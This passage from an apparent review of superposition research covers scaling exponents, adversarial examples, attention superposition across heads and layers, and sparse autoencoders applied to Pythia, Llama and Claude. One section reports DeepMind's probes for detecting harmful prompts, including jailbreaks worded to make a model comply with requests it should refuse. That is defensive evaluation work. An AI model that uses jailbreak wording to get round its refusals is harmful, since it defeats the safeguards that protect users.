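L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time (adjusted for the size of the training steps), ℓ is the number of layers, and the c's are constants that depend on the data and architecture. For a given number of parameters, the best shape makes the width term twice as large as the depth term. Doubling the width alone would then remove only a third of the loss due to limited size, while roughly quadrupling the number of parameters. Superposition therefore explains at most part of scaling, even by its proponents' account.

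The 1/m rule for overlaps follows from geometry and doesn't depend on the toy model. Using it to predict a model's loss also requires assuming that squared overlaps dominate the error and that features don't differ too much in frequency. The toy model supports these assumptions, but only for networks that do nothing except store and read features.

### How fast the loss falls during training

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether superposition also affects how fast a network learns. Their network had to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number, which was smaller for rarer features. In the version with superposition, a random matrix first compressed the features into fewer dimensions. The network then multiplied the compressed vector by a learned square matrix, expanded the result, and applied a bias and a ReLU.

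Without compression, the network learns the features one after another, each at a rate proportional to its frequency. Chen and colleagues proved that if feature i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a and its multiplier is 1/i^c, the loss falls with training time t as

1/t^((a + 2c − 1)/a)

When a = 1.1 and c = 0, the exponent without compression is 0.09, so doubling the training time removes about 6 per cent of the loss. With compression, the exponent is close to 1 for every a and c tested, so doubling the time removes about half.

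They attribute the difference to compression mixing the features, so that each parameter receives signals from both common and rare ones and the network learns them all at about the same pace. At one point in training, the uncompressed network had learned only about 400 of its 1,024 features, while the compressed one was making progress on all of them. The advantage is temporary, because the compressed network's loss eventually reaches a limit set by its width, while the uncompressed network's loss can keep falling towards zero.

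This result depends much more on the toy model than the 1/m rule does. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and they could not derive it. Their uncompressed network had neither, so it differs from the compressed networks in more than the amount of superposition. The final loss of the compressed networks fell as 1/K^1.30, where K is their width. Chen and colleagues call this consistent with the 2025 result, but 1.30 is well above the exponent of 1 that the geometric argument gives for these frequencies.

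The exponent of 1 doesn't seem to apply to language models either. In the formula from Liu and Gore, who also co-wrote the study of training time, the exponent for training time is 1/3, so doubling the time removes about 21 per cent of the loss that further training could remove. They attribute this to the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. When the correct distribution puts most of its weight on a few tokens, the gradients shrink as the model approaches it, however its features are arranged. The formula fits the Pythia models well, and two published estimates of Chinchilla's exponent for the amount of training data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3.

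### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Suppose an attacker may change each input feature by at most 0.05. Without interference from other features, the attacker can shift the network's reading of a feature by only 0.05. If 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, changing all of them in the right direction shifts the reading by another 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

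Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model in 2022. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to the attacks they derived, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how an attack overcomes a network's usual protection, a negative bias that can hide the small amount of interference from normal inputs. An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, which causes more interference than the bias can hide, and the false readings then pass to the next layer.

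In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a small linear classifier with more classes than dimensions. They proved that the best attack changes each input according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the directions for the wrong class and the right one. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is expected because the search follows nearly the same gradient as the formula in a linear network.

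Attacks designed for one network often transfer to another, which is hard to explain if each network has its own random flaws. Stevinson and colleagues found that 5 per cent of attacks transferred when two networks arranged their classes differently, and 98 per cent when the arrangements were alike. They also found the predicted pattern in image classifiers after adding a narrow layer to them. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

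If superposition were the main cause, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each learned feature's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features is

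F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four features with equal shares count as four. If one has 97 per cent of the activation and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. In 100 toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained image classifiers on attacked images. Superposition fell in some networks and rose in others:

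| Network and task | Change in effective features after training on attacks |
|---|---|
| Two classes | up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | up to four times as many |

Networks tended to lose features when they were small or the task was hard, and to gain them when they were large or the task was easy. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help defend it, while one without has to drop some. They could not explain some patterns, such as feature counts that rose under mild attacks and fell under stronger ones.

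These results refute the prediction that resistance to attacks always requires less superposition. They don't show that interference is harmless, because F counts features without measuring the angles between their directions. A network could add features while moving apart the ones an attacker would exploit. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability and propose testing this by limiting superposition directly.

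The basic attack needs only overlapping directions and a network that reads along them. Real classifiers can easily meet that condition: ResNet-18, when trained on ImageNet, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Researchers don't yet know how much of these classifiers' vulnerability comes from the overlap.

### Comparing networks with one another and with brains

Neuroscientists often show the same images to an animal and to an artificial network, then measure how similar the two sets of responses are. They use these scores to judge which network best models a brain area. In a common method, representational similarity analysis, they calculate how alike the responses to each pair of images are, once for the brain and once for the network, then correlate the two lists of similarities.

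Superposition can lower this score even if both systems represent the same features. Suppose "dog" overlaps with "red" in one system and with "round" in the other. A photo of a dog and a photo of a red car then produce similar responses in the first system but not in the second.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the size of this effect. The study came mainly from neuroscience laboratories, although one of its seven authors works at Anthropic. If a system turns a list of features z into neural responses Az, the similarity between its responses to images i and j is

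z_i^T G z_j, where G = A^T A

The matrix G contains the overlaps between all pairs of features. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the similarity score for two systems depends only on how alike their G matrices are. The same is true of centred kernel alignment, another popular measure, and linear regression behaves similarly.

When two systems each store the same n features in m neurons, using unrelated random directions, the score is about m/(m + n). Two systems with the same 1,000 features therefore score about 0.09 with 100 neurons each and 0.17 with 200. In simulations, some pairs of systems that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features compressed them more. A ranking of brain models could therefore be wrong about which network's features are most similar to the brain's. The effect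 could also explain why larger networks appear more alike, since they may compress their features less.

Liu, Issa and colleagues recommend recovering each network's features and comparing those. On artificial data, sparse autoencoders restored much of the lost similarity. On the image models DINO and CLIP, autoencoder features from one model usually predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. But the researchers had trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's, using twice as many features as neurons, so some improvement would be likely even without superposition.

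The theory doesn't use the toy model, and it involves no ReLU or training. It needs only overlapping directions that differ between the two systems, a condition that may fail in brains. Liu, Issa and colleagues acknowledge that some cells, such as those that respond to faces, have similar preferences across individuals and even species, which suggests that brains may reserve neurons for some important features. They didn't test brain recordings, so it is unknown how much superposition affects neuroscientists' published scores.

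## Superposition across attention heads and layers

If a network stores features in superposition, its individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and the same may be true of attention heads. A model could spread one attention operation over several heads or pack several operations into one head. Anthropic's researchers call this attention superposition. If it is common, studying a head alone can be misleading. Induction heads may be an exception, since a single head often does the matching and copying.

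### A toy model and its correction

Anthropic's first evidence of superposition across attention heads came from skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. A single head that learns both also makes errors such as "keep … in bay". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan called such patterns OV-incoherent. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which a few of these patterns, all starting with the same token, occurred more often than chance. When there were more patterns than heads, the models encoded each pattern across at least two heads. The researchers took this to be superposition, though they did not understand the algorithm the models used.

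In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm for a model with two heads. Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of these patterns, with zero loss. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes the word that would complete the pattern, so "in" promotes "mind" and "at" promotes "bay". The second head attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is missing, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output. If the first head adds 5 to a logit, the results are:

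| Current token | "Keep" earlier in the text? | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | yes | mind +5 | 0 | mind +5 |
| in | no | mind +5 | mind −5 | 0 |
| at | yes | bay +5 | 0 | bay +5 |
| at | no | bay +5 | bay −5 | 0 |

Adding "keep … under wraps" would require one more entry in each of the two heads, not a third head. In trained models, the heads divided the patterns between them and did not separate the two jobs this cleanly.

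The correction weakened the original claim. Superposition causes some interference in a network, but here two heads are enough and the cancellation is exact, so there is no interference. Anthropic's team wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

### Two attempts by outsiders

Later in 2023, Greenspan and Wynroe, working in a mentoring programme under Neel Nanda, proposed a different task. The input contains two signal tokens, each a 1, 2, 3 or 4, among irrelevant tokens, and ends with a 0. At the 0, the model has to identify which of ten possible pairs the signals form, ignoring order and counting repeats such as 3-3. The current token is now always 0, but what a head should copy from one signal depends on the other signal, which the head may not be attending to.

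Their model solved the task with two heads that rank the signals in opposite orders. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second prefers 1, then 4, 3 and 2. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The first head attends to the 3, which rules out a 2, so it promotes the answers 3-3, 3-4 and 1-3. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes 4-4, 3-4 and 2-4, and 3-4 is the only answer that both heads promote.

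A commenter on their post objected that one head can do this alone. The head attends equally to both signals, and each signal gives 3 points to its own double and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. With 3 and 4 as signals, 3-4 gets 4 points, 3-3 and 4-4 get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. The head needs only four dimensions, one for each possible signal. The commenter also objected more generally that spreading a computation over several heads is not the same as superposition. This model had more heads than it needed.

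One author largely agreed and wrote that the work seemed much less impressive in retrospect. The author added that two heads with only one dimension each can also solve the task, though they can't use the simple one-head solution. The author still found the opposite rankings interesting because they stop the two heads from attending to the same token and ignoring another.

Another group in the same programme tried to undo the spreading by training a replacement for an attention layer, called a gated attention block, with twice as many heads. For each head and each pair of positions, a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the attention weight, and a penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. One test model, with four heads and five of Anthropic's skip-trigrams, encoded four of the patterns in single heads and spread the fifth over all four heads. In the eight-head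 replacement, each pattern had its own head and survived the removal of any other head. This solution was possible because the replacement had more heads than patterns, and the experiment showed that training can find it. The group did not try the method on a language model.

### More operations than heads

Anthropic's next toy model had more operations than heads by design. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five imaginary heads, each with its own attention pattern A_i and OV matrix V_i, and trained a model with only two heads to imitate them. For each imaginary head, the model learns a pair of numbers, m_i, which set how much that head contributes to each of the two real ones. It uses the same numbers to mix the patterns and to mix the OV matrices. If X holds the residual stream at every position, multiplying out the mixtures gives an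 output, before a final ReLU, of

Σ_{i,j} (m_i · m_j) A_i X V_j

The terms with i = j are the operations the model should carry out. The others are interference, in which information moves along one head's pattern but passes through another head's OV matrix. The dot products m_i · m_j play the same role as the entries of W^T W in the toy model of superposition. This helps explain why the researchers found a very similar geometry when they plotted the five pairs of numbers as points.

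In the model, superposition generally appeared only when the OV matrices were sparse, meaning mostly zeros. The model also has an easier task than a real head, because it is given the attention patterns and can subtract one from another. A real head has to compute its own pattern using a softmax, which never produces negative weights.

### Evidence from language models

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), outside researchers mostly at Fudan University, published one of the first attempts to separate these operations in language models. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they trained a replacement for every attention layer in two public models. Each replacement was trained to predict the original layer's output from the same input. It has far more heads than the original, but each head can collect only a single number from the earlier positions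 and write it along a single direction. At each token, only the heads with the largest outputs are used.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Replacement heads per layer | Replacement heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Many of the replacement heads were narrower versions of familiar ones, such as heads that did induction only for surnames or only in Italian. In Llama, the researchers also found heads that specialise in arithmetic. For "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

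About 25 per cent of the replacement heads matched operations that the original model spreads over several heads. One that does induction for the word "you" drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer of Pythia. But both are induction heads, so this looks more like two heads sharing one task than a layer with too few heads for its tasks. He and colleagues also cite Krzyzanowski and colleagues' attempt to interpret every head in the smallest GPT-2, which failed for more than 90 per cent of them. That fits attention superposition, but researchers may also fail to interpret a head for other reasons.

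The 25 per cent figure depends partly on how the method divides attention. Each replacement head writes along one direction by design, so the method splits a broad copying head into many narrow ones. Groups of 64 or 128 replacement heads share one full-size QK circuit, because performance fell when He and colleagues made the circuits smaller. Most of the replacement heads stayed inactive.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea more directly in *Progress on Attention* (2025), where they trained "multitoken transcoders" on an 18-layer transformer. These learn a large set of features, here 100,000, and move each one between positions using its own fixed mixture of a layer's attention patterns. A version that restricted each feature to a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the unrestricted version's accuracy, and those features more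 often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

Some gap was likely anyway, because the unrestricted version can use everything available to the restricted one. Jermyn and colleagues treated the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition. They also found that attention features ranged smoothly in size, from narrow ones that move a single piece of information to broad ones that copy a lot at once. They had expected that the features might fall into two distinct types, narrow and broad.

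Their transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. In a multiple-choice question, for example, most of the interesting computation is in choosing which answer to attend to. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to split the QK circuit into matching pairs of query features and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more did not improve it. Some features were fairly abstract, such as induction on surnames or on syllables in words that begin with C or K. The reconstructed attention patterns were still not accurate enough.

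*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the weight matrices into components. It reports that most query and key components have non-zero weight in every head of their layer. The researchers call this weak evidence of computation spread across heads, since a non-zero weight may not do anything important. Anthropic also still studies individual heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) released *HeadVis*, a tool for examining them in large models.

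### Why many small heads help

Most of the theory comes from outside Anthropic. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025), who had earlier studied computation in superposition with Shavit, asked how many relationships between tokens a layer's QK circuits can store. The layer has to learn m′ relationships among m items, such as "Paris should attend to France". Given any selection of the items, it must then find every related pair. Adler measured the size of the layer by its total key dimension D, which is the number of heads times the width of each head's queries and keys. If the residual stream has d dimensions, D must be at least of order

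(m′/d) log(m²/m′)

The bound follows from a counting argument, like the earlier one for ANDs. There are roughly (m²/m′)^m′ possible sets of relationships, so specifying one takes about m′ log(m²/m′) bits. The query and key matrices together contain 2dD numbers.

Adler then considered the case in which each item has to attend to exactly one other. Even though no item attends to two places at once, one head may not be enough if there are more items than dimensions, because the items' directions then overlap and every relationship the head stores adds noise to its scores. In Adler's construction, a head of width k that serves B targets gives the correct one a score of about k, with noise of about (B/d)√(k log m).

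If one head serves all m items in d dimensions, its key dimension k must be of order (m/d)² log m for the correct score to stand out. If m/d heads serve d targets each, a key dimension of order log m per head is enough, for a total of order (m/d) log m. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, the single head therefore needs about eight times the total key dimension of the eight small heads, ignoring constants. Adler did not prove that every single-head design is this inefficient.

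The advantage requires a nonlinear step between the heads' scores and the decision. In the version that Adler analysed most fully, only the highest score from any head affects the decision. If the layer added the scores instead, several small heads would be equivalent to one large head. Adler also found the advantage with the usual softmax.

In experiments with 64 to 512 items, accuracy rose sharply once D passed a threshold that closely followed m log m/d (R² = 0.94). Several small heads often succeeded at sizes where one large head failed, and they also did better in a complete transformer layer that used GPT-2's token embeddings. When items overlapped less, a single head could do about as well, as the theory predicts.

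Adler's results support only half of the case for attention superposition, because each head in the construction stores many relationships but no relationship is spread across several heads.

### Finding the operations inside one head

If a head holds several operations, its QK matrix might reveal them. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_k^T, where the u's are at right angles to one another and so are the v's. These are the matrix's singular vectors. The score for a query r and a key s is then

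Σ_k σ_k (r · u_k)(v_k · s)

Each term depends on one direction in the query and one in the key. Ahmad and colleagues had found that a single head can carry out several independent computations along such directions. But every matrix can be decomposed this way, so the directions may not match the features a model uses.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the toy model of superposition. Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. They then trained the head to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. Those two features became orthogonal to all the others, and the head's strongest singular vectors lined up with them. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. In a larger network, all 20 pairs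 of features the head had to recognise lined up with singular vectors.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They used sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the heads involved in this task in Pythia-160M, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough by the end of training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the effect, so a few unusually large values of σ_k cannot explain it.

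A head has only as many pairs of singular vectors as it has dimensions, but Adler's construction can store far more relationships than that in each head. Franco and colleagues found some evidence that when a head has to recognise too many features, the least important ones share a pair of singular vectors. As Adler points out, researchers cannot yet count the relationships stored in a real model, so it is unclear how often features share a pair.

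### Shared work without a shortage of heads

Heads may also share work for reasons unrelated to a shortage. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, describes transformers trained on sequences generated jointly by several independent hidden processes. The correct computation is known exactly, and the models represent the processes in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. But the paper reports that the heads need not divide in the same way. A head may serve one process, share a process with other heads, or contribute to several.

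Several heads can share a computation because only their combined output has to be right. Suppose the correct update gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the one before it. A single head can attend in those proportions. Alternatively, two heads can each supply half of the output, one with weights of 1 and 0 and the other with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which average to the same result. Neither pattern is correct alone, so the researchers calculate the combined weights for each process, which they call effective subspace attention. These remain clear even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

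This offers another explanation for the evidence from language models. Forcing each feature to use one head would also hurt accuracy in a model that had plenty of heads but still spread a feature across several of them. The results from Fudan and Anthropic therefore support the claim that heads are not the natural units of attention more strongly than the claim that models have more attention operations than heads.

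### Features spread over several layers

Layers may not be natural units either. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that first appears in layer 3 may still be present in layer 12. Several layers may also represent something jointly. Anthropic's January 2024 notes describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished them, but the model still made sensible predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream, which a study of the neurons alone would miss. In the same notes, Anthropic invited outside researchers to build a toy language model with superposition across layers.

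Anthropic has led most of the work on this problem. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues there introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. If a_l is the activity of layer l, a crosscoder calculates one list of features f from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l a_l + b)

a′_l = D_l f + c_l

Training learns the matrices E_l and D_l and the vectors b and c_l by minimising the reconstruction error over all layers, plus a penalty that limits how many features are active. If a feature persists from layer 3 to layer 12, a crosscoder can represent it once, with a separate direction for each layer, whereas ten separate autoencoders would each have to learn it.

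Jermyn and colleagues applied a similar idea to attention by training sparse autoencoders on the information that heads make available for copying in layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. Jermyn and colleagues call this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. But the joint autoencoder would also need half as many if both layers merely read the same features from the residual stream. The result shows that the layers have much in common, but does not establish that they carry out one operation together.

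### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Researchers who have found the features in two layers usually want to know how the first set affects the second. Overlap makes this difficult too. Olah set out the mathematics in Anthropic's May 2023 notes. Let w_ij be the strength with which feature j in the first layer should affect feature i in the second. If their directions are x_j and y_i, the weight matrix is approximately

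W = Σ_{i,j} w_ij y_i x_j^T

The connection that one then measures from feature l to feature k is

y_k^T W x_l = Σ_{i,j} w_ij (y_k · y_i)(x_j · x_l)

Suppose the only intended connection runs from "Paris" to "France", with a strength of 1. If "Berlin" overlaps with "Paris" by 0.2, "Berlin" also activates "France", with a strength of 0.2. If "Spain" overlaps with "France" by 0.2, "Berlin" activates "Spain" with a strength of 0.04. Neither connection has any purpose. Anthropic's researchers returned to such connections in July 2025 and called them interference weights.

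Interference weights add up when a matrix holds many connections. If two layers each have 10,000 features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature has 10 intended connections of strength 1, the formula implies almost 100 million unintended connections with a typical strength of about a third. Nearly 200,000 of these would be stronger than 1, compared with 100,000 intended connections in total. The strongest weights alone would therefore not reveal the real circuit.

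Some of this interference is useful. Olah noted that connections can reinforce one another, whereas interference between features always seems to do harm. For example, if "Paris" and "Berlin" should both activate "capital city", their overlap strengthens both connections. Sparsity also limits the damage to the model, because an interference weight has an effect only when the feature it starts from is active. Sparsity does not help a researcher who reads the circuit from the weights, because all the connections are present there at once.

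## Attempts to recover the features from superposition

Overlapping directions make a network hard to interpret even for someone who knows its features, and nobody knows the features of a language model. Elhage and colleagues therefore outlined a research programme in their 2022 paper and defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features. With a complete list, researchers could try to show that no feature related to deception takes part in a given circuit, and they might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

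Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get such a list. Researchers can train a model that has no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by reducing superposition during training and then looking for the features. At the point where training ends, a slight change in the amount of superposition barely affects the loss, so a model with a little less superposition should perform almost as well, and its features might be easier to find.

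### Networks with one feature per neuron

In the toy models, a penalty on hidden activity removes superposition but also raises the loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports a case without this trade-off. The data had 512 sparse features, about eight of them active at a time. A random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover them. Depending on the learning rate, training produced very different networks with the same loss. In some, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the other extreme, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one dedicated neuron.

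The single-feature neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference, so Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1. With biases that low, no neuron fires, the gradient is zero and the network cannot learn. They therefore let weight decay pull the biases slowly towards zero until some neurons began to fire. Networks trained this way reliably ended up with mostly single-feature neurons.

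The drawback was that these networks were much wider, with 16 neurons for each input dimension, whereas a transformer's MLP layer typically has four. A simple attempt to reduce the computation in the wide layer by forcing the model to be sparse raised the loss considerably.

Anthropic later gave up this route for a different reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company's researchers had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, is present, each calls for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

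| Neuron fires for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's token | B's, C's or D's, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A or B | A's or B's, equally likely | C's or D's, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss when the model is scored by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. Language models train on cross-entropy. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error, under which single-feature neurons can do just as well as mixed ones. Their result was correct but did not carry over to cross-entropy.

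Some researchers still pursue the first route. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on "interpretability-by-design", which includes training models with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention.

### Sparse autoencoders

The second route starts from a trained model's activations. If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, researchers can look for a set of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists were already working on it in the 1990s.

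A sparse autoencoder is a simple way to attempt it. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = ReLU(E a + b)

a′ = D f + c

and training minimises

L = ‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

Each column of D is a learned direction of length 1, and f_i is the strength with which direction i is active. There are usually many more directions than dimensions in a. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty, pushes most of the f_i to zero. The length is fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making f small and D large.

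The penalty also makes the values of f too small. Suppose one direction is exactly right, its true strength is 2 and λ is 1. The loss is then (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5 instead of 2. Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only the k largest values of f.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method in 2022 in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known feature directions, using twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, even with eight times as many learned directions as features. This slightly surprised the researchers, because an autoencoder might have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions.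 An outside replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), confirmed the result.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the three researchers looked for other signs of success. One was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, since there are many ways to learn wrong features and only one way to learn the right ones. Agreement peaked at the correct size on the toy data, but on a six-layer language model, autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the other signs were also unclear. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected these autoencoders had not been trained for long enough. He also regretted a tentative estimate that a 256-dimensional residual stream held over 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

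### From small models to Claude

Two teams took up the method in parallel. One, supervised by Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and scored the learned features automatically. They used a language model to describe each feature from passages that activated it, then to predict the feature's activity on other text from that description. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

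In the early layers, the features scored far higher than individual dimensions, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores also varied widely between features. The first five in one layer ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for the number 5 and some names.

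Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model does. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", they changed the model's answer by editing features one at a time, and needed fewer edits than with principal components. This is better evidence than the descriptions, because it shows that the directions isolate something the model uses.

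Bricken and colleagues, the other team, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and closely examined one with 4,096 features. They chose sparse autoencoders, which are about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, because they worried that the stronger dictionary-learning algorithms they had tried might recover features the model itself cannot access.

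Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Changing a feature's strength changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

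| Features in the autoencoder | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Superposition remained unsolved by the 2022 definition. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it faithfully captured the model's computation.

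Even so, the method spread quickly. Google DeepMind released a large collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models, and the Fudan group behind the replacement attention heads did the same for Llama. Anyone could look up what a feature responds to on a website called Neuronpedia. Researchers competed to improve the balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction because it was easy to measure, though it wasn't why they wanted the features.

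### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of autoencoder features on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. An ordinary linear probe reads every dimension of the residual stream and may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

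They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, but the test set used different ones. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on prompts like those in its training data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

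Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether access to autoencoder features would improve results on new data for a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data.

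Having autoencoder probes available did not improve the practitioner's results on average. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. The researchers then made the tasks harder, because good features should help most when data is poor. They used as few as two training examples, made one class rare and, in a direct comparison with an ordinary probe, flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoder features gave no average advantage in any of these conditions. They also often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but on French translations its score fell from 0.99 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

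Some apparent successes depended on a weak comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the autoencoder probe each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. But the ordinary probes had used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described this as a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever they found a stronger method to compare against.

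The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Their team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the method to fail.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models, and other standard measures of quality were broadly similar. One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "the" in either kind of network. A sensible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it. Borobia and colleagues'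 measurements of overlap, by contrast, differed between a trained model and a random copy.

### The defenders' reply and the state of use

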